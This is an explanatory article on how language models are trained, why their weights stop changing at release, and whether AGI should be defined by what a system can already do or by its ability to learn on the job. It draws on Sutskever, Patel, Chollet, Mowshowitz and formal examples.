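# Learning ability versus acquired competence as the definition of AGI

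## How language models learn, and when they stop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's, but people disagree about what a system must do to qualify. One test is whether it already performs most tasks, or most paid work, at least as well as people do. Another is whether it can learn any task a person can learn, from about as much experience as a person needs. In 2025 several well-known figures argued for the second test, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward. They pointed out that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, stop learning when their training ends. Patel called this a "huge huge problem", according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication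 Transformer. Whether he was right depends on what "learning" means inside such a system and what happens to it on the day of release.

### What training changes

A language model is a neural network, a very large mesh of simple units joined by connections. Each connection carries a number, its weight, which sets how strongly activity in one unit influences the next. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words, turned into numbers), passes through many layers of units, and comes out as a list of probabilities, one for every token that might follow. One can write this as

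p(next token) = f(θ, x)

where x is the text so far and θ stands for all the weights together. Apart from a little randomness in picking a token from the list, only θ and x affect what the model writes.

The weights start out random, and so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by a procedure called gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction makes the error smaller:

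new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error for that weight)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Every stage of training uses some version of this rule, but the stages differ in the training data and in how the developer scores errors.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. Once training has adjusted the model's weights enough to raise that probability to 0.9, the error is about 0.1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is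 a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it can be awkward to use. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) had to add stop signals to their tests because base models sometimes answered a question and then continued into the next one.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions with good answers, or a large set of radiological images for a model meant to help radiologists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own answers, and training rewards the ones people prefer. Both methods adjust the weights from pretraining somewhat further, and the result is an assistant that answers questions.

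Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, so it needs no example solutions or human ratings. It relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than showing how to reach it. A program can compare a sum with the known result, for example, or run tests on a piece of software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, stresses that this program judges the answers without a human or a second neural network. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the procedure. The computer draws a question Q from a collection, and the model writes several candidate solutions, a₁ to a_G. A checking program V then gives each solution a reward, rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like the rewarded ones more likely and solutions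 like the others less likely. If two of eight attempts at an equation succeed, the model becomes a little more likely to reason as it did in those two, although nobody has shown it a worked solution. After a great many rounds, the model is markedly better at mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check.

Engineers, rather than the network itself, collect the data, design the rewards and decide when to stop training. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts. The paper contrasts this with a toddler who, given a new toy, may poke at it, watch another child or ask an adult, and who switches between these without being told to.

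### What happens at release

The developer stops adjusting a model's weights at release. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its documentation that "Model weights are fixed for a given ID", where an ID is the name of one particular version. One sign of this is the model's knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The model may know nothing of later events unless someone supplies the information. Dupoux and his co-authors say that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*".

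A single set of weights stops learning when training ends, but the product as a whole can still change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers gather feedback after release, fine-tune further and connect their models to databases of recent facts. Developers make these changes on their own schedule. Transformer points out that praise or correction in a chat does not change the weights at the time.

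So θ stays fixed, and within a session only x changes, growing with each user message and each reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the service "stateless", meaning that to continue a conversation, the programmer must send the entire history again with every request. The programmer can even write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. (Anthropic also offers, on a trial basis, to store the history itself, but a thread stored this way expires five minutes after its last request.) A new session starts with an empty history and includes nothing from the last one unless a person or program copies it across.

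A model can still improve within one session. If you tell it that a "florp" is a box of twelve eggs and ask how many eggs are in five florps, it will answer sixty, even though the word never appeared in its training. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means improvement within one session from material in the model's input, with no change to the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it on a large scale in 2020. In the notation above, training changes θ and so affects every later answer to everyone, while in-context learning changes x and affects only answers whose input contains the new material. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, considers "learning" a misnomer here because he thinks the word implies a lasting change in the learner. That objection will matter less to people who care mainly about what the system can do now, but much of the later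 argument over notes and long inputs depends on it.

### Why developers do not simply leave training on

The obvious remedy would be to keep updating the weights after release. The goal, called continual learning, is for a model to gain new knowledge and skills after deployment and keep them, without losing what it knew before. Avoiding that loss is difficult because a network that trains on something new tends to lose abilities it already had, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

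A network with only two weights can show how learning a new task can make a network fail at an earlier one. The network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Task A is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which the network does when both weights are 1. Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). The network answers 1, so training on B increases w₁ until it reaches 3. Training doesn't change w₂, because the second input is zero and w₂ therefore has no effect on the error. The network now answers B correctly, but it answers 4 instead of 2 on task A.

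The damage to A went undetected during training on B, which measured only the error on B. The two tasks did not conflict, since the network would do both with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on a mixture of A and B examples finds those values. Erden makes the same point about real networks. They can learn tasks together but fail when trained on the same tasks one after the other, so a lack of capacity cannot be the general explanation.

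The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran into the problem in 1989 while teaching a network addition as a child might learn it. They first trained it until it had mastered the seventeen sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and the same sums reversed. They then trained it on the corresponding sums with a two. After one round of the new training, the network could no longer answer the first set properly, and it got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

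Modern language models have the same weakness, at least when nobody takes precautions. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with two million weights, on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and a variant of addition that keeps only the last three digits of the sum. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They also tested a method called replay, which mixes old material in with the new. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the old tasks. Adding these examples to the training data eliminated the forgetting. A model with about a billion weights similarly kept almost all of its general knowledge while learning a language for designing computer chips. In that case, training penalised any change in the model's predictions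 on text it had generated.

Marek and colleagues also measured a limit to replay. A very small model that had already trained on about 17,000 tokens per weight was near its capacity, and it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. This matters commercially because companies often train comparatively small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

Studies differ on how serious forgetting is. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which studied models of up to 12 billion weights, treats it as inevitable when developers train a language model further, though one change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of it in the stable runs. Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate losses across almost 30 combinations of model and further training of the sort that developers use in practice. They counted the test questions that a model got right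 before the further training and wrong afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Losses were worst for cultural and factual knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved. Some of the apparent losses may be knowledge that the model still has but no longer produces in response to the same question.

These results conflict less than they first seem to. A developer can limit forgetting by preparing a large batch of new material, mixing in some of the old, and testing the model before release. This is harder when a model learns on the job, because lessons arrive one at a time and in no convenient order. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* argues that, in a network that recognises spoken words, the fast weight changes needed to learn one new word would overwrite other words that depend on the same connections. Replay could protect those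 words, but each small lesson would then require rehearsing much else. Erden expects the storage and computing this requires to become impractical over a long working life. Self-generated examples remove the need to store old data, but they still have to be processed.

Even if forgetting were solved, a company would have reasons to hesitate before letting a released model keep learning. Transformer observes that if a model updated itself on whatever users told it, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Many customers also usually share one set of weights, so a correction that is right for one firm may be wrong for another. And because the model would keep changing, the developer's pre-release safety tests would no longer fully describe it.

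### Monday and Tuesday

People mostly escape catastrophic forgetting, and the usual explanation is that the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds. As Singh and Schapiro (2026) summarise it in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, the hippocampus quickly records each new episode and keeps it separate from the others, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. Over time, the hippocampus replays its episodes to the neocortex, much like the replay used in training networks. Singh and Schapiro add that the division is less clean than this, since the hippocampus also seems to pick up general patterns within minutes or hours.

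Suppose a firm hires a bookkeeper and starts using a language model for the same work. On Monday morning, both convert a Danish supplier's invoice into euros at the exchange rate on the day of payment. The manager tells each of them that the firm always uses the rate on the invoice date. Both get it right for the rest of Monday, the bookkeeper because she remembers the instruction and the model because the instruction is still in its input.

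On Tuesday the bookkeeper still knows the rule. Her hippocampus stored the episode at once, and the connections that hold it began to stabilise within minutes or hours. The slower transfer to long-term storage takes days to years, according to *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026). She may forget the rule and need to be told again, but learning it does not make her forget double-entry bookkeeping, and she will probably apply it to a Swedish invoice without being told to.

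On Tuesday the model starts a new session. Its weights have not changed, and the manager's correction is no longer in its input, so it is as likely to use the wrong rate as it was on Monday morning. If the manager reopens Monday's conversation, the software sends the old text again and the model uses the right rate. Adding the correction to the model's standing instructions would have the same effect, because they are also part of the input. The weights will reflect the correction only if the developer trains a later version on that conversation or others like it. That version would then go to every customer, including those who convert at the date of payment, for whom the correction would be wrong.

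The dispute over AGI is about whether "general" should describe the fixed product or the ability to learn. On the first view, the model did the job on Monday afternoon as well as the bookkeeper did, and a product that can do enough jobs that well deserves to be called general, regardless of what it retains on Tuesday. On the second view, picking up the rule and keeping it was the part of the job that required general intelligence.

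## Two definitions of AGI: able to do the work, or able to learn it

The best-known definition of AGI describes what a system can already do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it that April. In April 2026 OpenAI published another set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as increasingly about the present and not just about a future AGI, but academic papers on the meaning of AGI continued to cite the 2018 definition.

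OpenAI's definition sets a high bar by requiring systems to outperform people, not merely equal them. But it gives no figure for "most", does not list the work, and places no condition on how a system acquired its skill. A system that learned accounting from ten thousand textbooks counts the same as one that learned it on the job, provided both do the accounts correctly. Other versions require only that systems match people. All of these can be called the competence definition, since they judge a system by what it can already do.

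Sutskever proposed a different target in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that early game-playing programs were called "narrow AI" because they could do only one thing, such as beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess. The term "general AI" caught on as the opposite, an AI that can do everything. Pretraining then seemed to deliver it, because more pretraining made a model better at almost everything at once. Sutskever thinks that the ideas of general AI and pretraining together "overshot the target". By their standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning to make up for it.

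Sutskever would like to build something more like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager and gifted student who knows rather little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing such a system would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel then contrasted a finished mind that knows how to do every job in the economy with a mind that can learn to do every job. Sutskever confirmed that he was proposing the mind that can learn.

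Patel attributed the idea of a finished mind, one that can already do every job, to OpenAI's Charter. That is a little unfair, since the Charter requires only most work. He was also asking about superintelligence, which Sutskever's company, SSI, hopes to build, so Sutskever was agreeing to something more ambitious than an ordinary human learner. The learning definition of AGI requires only human-level learning, meaning that the system can learn anything a person can, from about as much experience.

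Both ideas long predate language models. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the learning view to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine might acquire skills much as a child does. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. In 1968, Marvin Minsky instead defined AI by the tasks that machines should perform. His approach dominated for so long that AI textbooks often did not mention learning until the mid-1980s.

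François Chollet, then at Google, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of practice it has had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and spend the same number of hours on a set of unfamiliar games, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent. Chollet calls skill itself "merely the output" of intelligence, and he doesn't count it because a program can be skilled without being good at learning. Nobody is born knowing chess, so if a person plays well, we can infer that she is good at learning. We can't infer this about a program, because its developers can give it whatever level of skill they want with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

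Chollet uses "skill program" for a trained network that no longer changes, and reserves "intelligent system" for the procedure that produced it. On this account, a language model after release looks much like a skill program, although in-context learning makes the distinction less clear. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems fair, since most people would not consider an elderly judge unintelligent for now being slow to pick up new software if she reasons superbly from what she knows.

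### The definitions as conditions

Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever gives a formula, so the two conditions below are this reference's own formalization. Let T be the set of tasks that count. For each task t in T, h(t) is the performance of a competent worker, and n(t) is the experience a typical human novice needs to reach that performance. P(t, e) is the system's performance on t after an amount e of experience with it.

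Competence: P(t, 0) ≥ h(t) on at least a share θ of the tasks in T.

Learning: P(t, e) ≥ h(t) for some e ≤ k × n(t), on nearly every task in T.

A system meets the competence condition if it is already as good as a competent worker at a large enough share of tasks when deployed. It meets the learning condition if it gets that good at nearly every task after at most k times the experience a novice needs. It must also keep each skill while it learns the others. Otherwise, a network with catastrophic forgetting could pass even though it lost each skill when it learned the next.

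Experience counts from the day the system is first given the task, so e excludes pretraining, just as n(t) excludes a novice's childhood and schooling. This favors language models, which are trained on far more text than anyone could read, and Chollet would want to correct for the difference.

The share θ sets how much work a system may be unable to do. Taken literally, "most" means anything above 0.5, so a system could qualify while being unable to do nearly half of all work. Someone who expects AGI to leave no job for people to do needs a θ close to 1.

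The multiple k sets how slow a learner may be. A k of 1 would be too strict, because if n(t) is the median time that people take, half of all human novices would fail on any given job. With k at 2 or 3, most people pass. With k at 1,000, a system could take the equivalent of 2,000 years to learn a trade that a person learns in two, which could hardly be called learning as people do.

The choice of T matters most, because it determines whether plumbing and nursing count or only work at a computer, and whether tasks count equally or in proportion to wages. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proves that "this system is AGI" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the tasks and their weights. If a system does one task well and another badly, and the pass mark lies between its two scores, it passes when only the first task counts and fails when only the second does. Majumdar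 also provides a precedent for keeping the two conditions apart, since breadth and adaptivity are separate axioms among the nine that his definition of AGI requires.

Majumdar has another objection to defining AGI as the capacity to learn any task at all, based on the "no free lunch" theorem in learning theory. Under this theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a learner has seen the sequence 1, 1, 1 and must guess whether the next number is 1 or 0. If every continuation is equally likely, a learner that bets on the pattern will be right half the time, the same as one that bets against it. Learning therefore works only in a world with regularities that the learner is disposed to look for.

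The definition avoids this problem because the words "a person can learn" limit T to tasks that suit the human mind. Majumdar would reply that the definition then gets all its content from that limit, and that "human" is a vague standard because people differ so much. Both points are right, but they apply equally to the competence definition, which also depends on a list of tasks and a choice of people to compare with.

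### Ten jobs

Suppose there are ten jobs of equal weight, which human novices need between four months and two years to learn. In this example, θ is 0.8 and k is 2. "Nearly every" means at least 95 per cent, so a system has to master all ten jobs.

System A can do nine of the ten jobs competently on the day it arrives, but it never improves. System B arrives able to do only one. Copies of B then start work on all ten and pool what they learn, and after six months B can do every job. Patel raised the possibility of this kind of pooling with Sutskever and pointed out that human minds can't do it.

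| | Jobs on arrival | Jobs after six months | Competence definition | Learning definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 9 | Met | Not met |
| System B | 1 | 10 | Not met | Met |
| A trained bookkeeper | 1 | 1 or 2 | Not met | Met, or nearly |

A meets the competence definition with a share of 0.9, while B's share on arrival is 0.1. B meets the learning definition because its six months are at most 1.5 times what a novice needs, even for the quickest job. Any copy of B that the developer deploys after those six months will do all ten jobs on arrival and so meet the competence definition too, while A will not have changed.

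A fails the learning definition on only one of the ten jobs. It meets the condition on the other nine without learning anything, because it needs no experience and so uses less than k × n(t). If its developers had also trained it for the tenth job, it would have met the learning definition while still being unable to learn. This loophole exists only while the list of jobs is fixed. If two new jobs appear a year later, A's share falls to nine out of twelve, or 0.75, and it no longer meets even the competence definition, while B starts learning the new work. The learning condition therefore needs a T that includes tasks nobody could have prepared the system for, which is why Chollet specifies tasks "not known in advance".

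A's score also depends on how the jobs are weighted. If the one job that A cannot do accounts for 30 per cent of all wages, A scores 0.9 when jobs are weighted equally and 0.7 when they are weighted by wages.

### Does a person have to pass?

The bookkeeper in the table has a share of 0.1, which would be far smaller if the table listed every occupation in the economy. She does much better on the learning definition, because she could retrain for most of the other nine jobs in about the usual time. Learning all of them one after another might take her a decade, but the condition applies to each job separately. Her case illustrates Sutskever's complaint that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes them appears to be flawed.

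Whether it has depends on who is supposed to do all this work. OpenAI's sentence uses the plurals "systems" and "humans", and the natural comparison is with the people who do each kind of work. The system's accounts would be compared with those of accountants, and its translations with those of translators. Humans collectively do all ten jobs, so on this reading the competence definition sets a standard for a whole workforce, and it is not a paradox that a single bookkeeper scores low.

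Sutskever's remark does refute another reading, in which AGI is a single mind about as general as one person and must be able to do most jobs from the start. No person has ever met that standard, so it cannot be what "as general as a person" means. Anyone who uses the competence definition should probably drop the phrase "human-level" and say which humans they mean. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes the same demand of AGI definitions in general in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, because the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert and the entire human population set very different thresholds.

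Under the workforce reading, however, ten separate programs that can each do one job would together score 10 out of 10, and it is hard to see what would be general about them. Kriuk (2026) objects in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that a very large collection of narrow abilities can nearly satisfy a definition that counts tasks and still lack whatever people meant by general intelligence.

Some researchers deny that people are general even in what they can learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution equipped us to adapt within a small range of tasks and that we cannot perceive what lies outside it. Its example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who represents the best that human adaptation can do but plays far worse than a program that is not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who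 heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected in December 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

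The answer is convincing, but it does not refute the learning definition, which requires only the ability to learn the tasks that people can learn. Chollet is just as emphatic that human intelligence is specialised. He notes that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest. He still measures intelligence against the human range of tasks because it is the only range that we know how to assess.

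### What counts as learning

By 2026, several authors had classified the rival definitions of AGI. Their schemes differ in many ways, but all of them separate doing tasks from learning them. Goldfeder and colleagues place each definition on two axes. One runs from systems that can do tasks "out of the box" to systems that can learn them, and the other is the scope of the tasks, from anything at all to important things that humans can do. Kriuk groups definitions into four families, based on breadth of tasks, the ability to learn new tasks, a list of abilities such as memory and planning, or a single underlying mechanism. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, with the Charter under economic substitution and Chollet under skill acquisition, then regroups them into those based on output and those based on the capacity behind it.

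Aguilera Briones also shows that the separation affects whether a system counts as AGI. The test case is the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition by task performance supported the claim. Chollet's did not, and the Charter's gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence is old by the standards of the field, but the disagreement has continued as systems have improved. In September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it, two researchers gave opposite opinions in Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI had arrived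 years earlier with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than we do from far less reading. They could disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed on all its test results.

Kriuk's main criticism of the learning definition is that "learning" is ambiguous. It might mean that a user puts some examples in the prompt, that an engineer fine-tunes the model, or that the developer trains it again from the start. Unless the definition says which of these count, a system could satisfy it by imitating learning on a task that its broad pretraining had already covered. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, has a similar worry about dictionary definitions, in which to "learn well" may mean different things for a person and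 a machine.

The conditions above deal with part of this. They compare performance before and after a certain amount of experience, so it doesn't matter whether the change happened in weights, in stored text or in a brain, as long as it lasts. If pretraining had already covered the task, the system would be competent at e = 0, and the tester would know to choose a less familiar one. But the conditions don't specify who does the adapting. When an engineer spends a month preparing data and adjusting settings so that a model can take on a new job, some of the learning is the engineer's. Kriuk calls a system narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever its circumstances change. By this test, an engineer who retrains a model changes it from outside, but a manager who tells the bookkeeper to use the exchange rate on the invoice date does not, since she does the rest herself. A reasonable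 rule would be to allow the system as much instruction as a human novice gets, and no more.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, prefer to drop the term AGI. They want any goal for the field to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, the Charter's definition fails the last requirement, because testing a system on most valuable work means testing it on an ever-growing list of tasks. They argue that learning has an obvious measure in the speed of adaptation to something new. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They do not expect a single system to be best at everything, and they think that different systems should predict protein structures and fold laundry.

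This is close to the learning definition, but it measures speed by the clock rather than sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs. A program that teaches itself a game by playing ten million rounds overnight has adapted quickly, and Goldfeder and colleagues welcome this kind of practice in simulation. But it falls far short of the learning condition, because no novice needs ten million rounds. The difference may not matter for a board game, but it matters for a job in which practice means dealing with real customers, who arrive no faster for a program than for a person. Someone also still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

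### When the task lasts a year

The two definitions are closer than the ten-job example suggests, because workers also learn on the job, and a competence definition can count learning as one of the tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues, which rate systems by their performance, include learning new skills among the tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a standard that also includes it and requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats learning as one of several abilities that an AGI should have. Chollet denies that skill at any ordinary task demonstrates intelligence, but he makes an exception for the task of acquiring a broad range of skills.

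Adding learning to the list has little effect if it is only one item. If the tenth job, the one System A cannot do, is "learn something new", A still scores 0.9 and passes. The competence definition can include the learning definition in this way only if learning is compulsory.

Longer tasks do more to bring the two definitions together. "Correct the grammar in this article" takes an hour, and everything the worker needs is on the page or in a general education. "Be this firm's editor for a year" is also a task that people are paid to do, but the editor has to learn on the job which writers need encouragement, what the readers complain about and which house rules the director cares about. Nobody could have put this information into the training data, because much of it was never written down and some of it had not happened yet. The task also limits how much experience the editor can learn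 from. An editor who needs fifty years of feedback to understand the readers will fail, because the job provides only one year of it.

Lengthening the tasks can therefore reverse the results for A and B. On one-hour tasks, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1. On a one-year assignment, B does poor work for the first six months, and an employer might well prefer A. Over ten years, those six months are 5 per cent of the time, while A is still making the mistakes about the firm that it made in its first week. If competence means doing the whole assignment well, the competence definition comes closer to favouring the same system as the learning definition as the assignment gets longer.

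The two definitions are still not fully equivalent. The editor's year requires learning a great deal about one firm and its readers, but all of it builds on a profession the editor already knew. A system could handle that year perfectly, and similar years in most other occupations that existed when it was trained, yet be unable to learn a new occupation from scratch. It would meet even a strict competence definition with year-long tasks, but it would lack this ability, which Sutskever's 15-year-old has.

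## Whether skills trained in advance are enough to do a job

The practical case for the learning definition rests on the claim that nobody could fully train for most jobs in advance, just as nobody could for the editor's year. If that is true, a system that cannot learn will also fail any serious test of competence. But if developers can teach the skills for most jobs before release, a fixed system could do those jobs, and its inability to learn might not matter much.

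The best-known argument that skills trained in advance are not enough to do a job comes from work on a podcast. Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips worth posting and help him write essays. These were short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so they should have suited the models perfectly. He rated the results 5 out of 10. He was more bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good without anyone designing a separate training exercise for each part of their work. They improved by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience liked.

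The models improved within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it suggested were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph from scratch and showed it the result, its next suggestions were often good. But this improvement was lost when the session ended. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because data on them was easy enough to collect.

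### The saxophone pupil

Patel compares prompting a model to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A pupil tries to play, and the teacher sends her away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. He fails, and the teacher improves the notes for the next one. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play. Patel still used the analogy in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the line of pupils is endless and they write the notes themselves, much as models now save notes from one session to the next.

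In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the 2025 essay point by point. He questions the saxophone example because a model can take in hundreds of thousands of words of notes, look up far more and use software tools, and because the teacher can send in the same pupil, in the same state of mind, as often as he likes. Mowshowitz is also confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He probably could, but then he would have done the learning himself, and Patel does not deny that an engineer can build in a skill.

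A better reply is that the analogy depends on the pupils being beginners. A professional saxophonist who read that the drummer rushes the second chorus could adjust at once. A model doing accounts is more like the professional, and the bookkeeping firm's rule about exchange rates fits in a sentence. A model is more like the beginner when it needs a skill that its training never covered and that nobody can put into words. Patel's editing is somewhere in between, because the models can already edit but his taste is hard to describe.

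Mowshowitz has a simpler answer to the essay example. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Patel can save some and supply them at the start of every session. That seems right, at least for style, but it works less well for the editors, who kept improving on their own and whose lessons Patel could not have listed in advance. Patel also complained that the programming tool Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session omitted the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as human programmers do.

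Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose response Mowshowitz reprints, agrees that learning on the job is very useful and doubts that AI will automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thinks that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody has yet turned this into an easy product feature. He also rejects the idea that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from what people do. He thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Greenblatt says that models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each case, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking.

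Skills trained in advance may be enough to do a job, but the learning definition is itself a matter of degree, because it depends on how much more experience a system needs than a novice does. Greenblatt has given a reason to expect this gap to close, but that doesn't show that a system can do a job without closing it.

### Common skills and local ones

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that this misses what makes human workers valuable. The biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, and new small tasks specific to that lab keep coming up. Building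 a training pipeline for each one wouldn't be worthwhile, whereas a person can learn them from a few remarks and some practice.

The usual reply is that a developer has to train a model only once and can spread the cost over every later use. Patel himself writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before she could program would not be worth training. A model, though, can read them all and then use what it learned in billions of sessions. Developers can also train models for the usual tasks of an accountant or a software engineer, because those tasks are common. Patel takes the growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign of how much training in advance is worth.

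Both arguments hold, for different skills. Let F be the cost of training a skill in advance, L the cost of letting one deployed copy learn it on the job, mistakes included, and m the number of workplaces that need it. Advance training is cheaper when

F < m × L

Suppose that realistic practice with a spreadsheet program costs $10 million to build, and that a model able to learn on the job would waste $200 at each workplace learning the program. Advance training is cheaper if more than 50,000 workplaces need the skill. Now suppose that a training pipeline for the macrophage slides costs $20,000, and that teaching a good learner takes $200 of the biologist's time. Only one laboratory prepares slides this way, so advance training costs a hundred times as much as teaching the model on the job.

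How far a fixed system can get therefore depends on how much of the work can only be learned on the job. In December, Patel thought that a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgment or context learned on the job, and that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job. That claim is too strong, since in his own essay of the following June he mentions bank tellers and travel agents, whose work was predictable enough for older technology to take over. He also treats the amount of work that nobody can train for in advance as varying from job to job. Mowshowitz suspects that Patel's own job misleads him. He thinks most hours of white-collar work are not bespoke and leave no subtle knowledge behind. For example, more than 99 per cent of the steps in preparing someone's taxes come up often, and an AI can ask the taxpayer about the rest, as an accountant would.

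Even a small share of workplace-specific tasks that training didn't cover can be a nuisance. If training has prepared a model for 99 per cent of Patel's hundred things a day and it gets the rest wrong, it makes one mistake every working day. At 99.9 per cent, it makes one every two weeks. A new employee may well do worse in her first month, but she won't repeat most of her mistakes, while a fixed model makes the same one whenever the same situation arises. Mowshowitz would train the model to pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as companies tell human staff to do. This prevents the damage, but the supervisor will get the same question each time the situation recurs.

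Besides frequency, whether developers can train for a skill depends on a condition that Patel calls "grindability" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). To teach programming, a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature. But Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to practise on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, and this will get easier as models get better at coding. But nobody can build an imitation of an election campaign or a lawsuit that is good enough to practise on. A real one may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed. There are many trial lawyers, so m is large, but F may be more than anyone could pay.

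### Patel's dilemma

In his December essay, Patel treats AI developers' own behaviour as evidence about how close AGI is. Developers buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and a supply chain has grown up to provide them. Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, in which case this training is pointless, or they will not, in which case AGI is not imminent. He points out that people do not rehearse every piece of software they might use.

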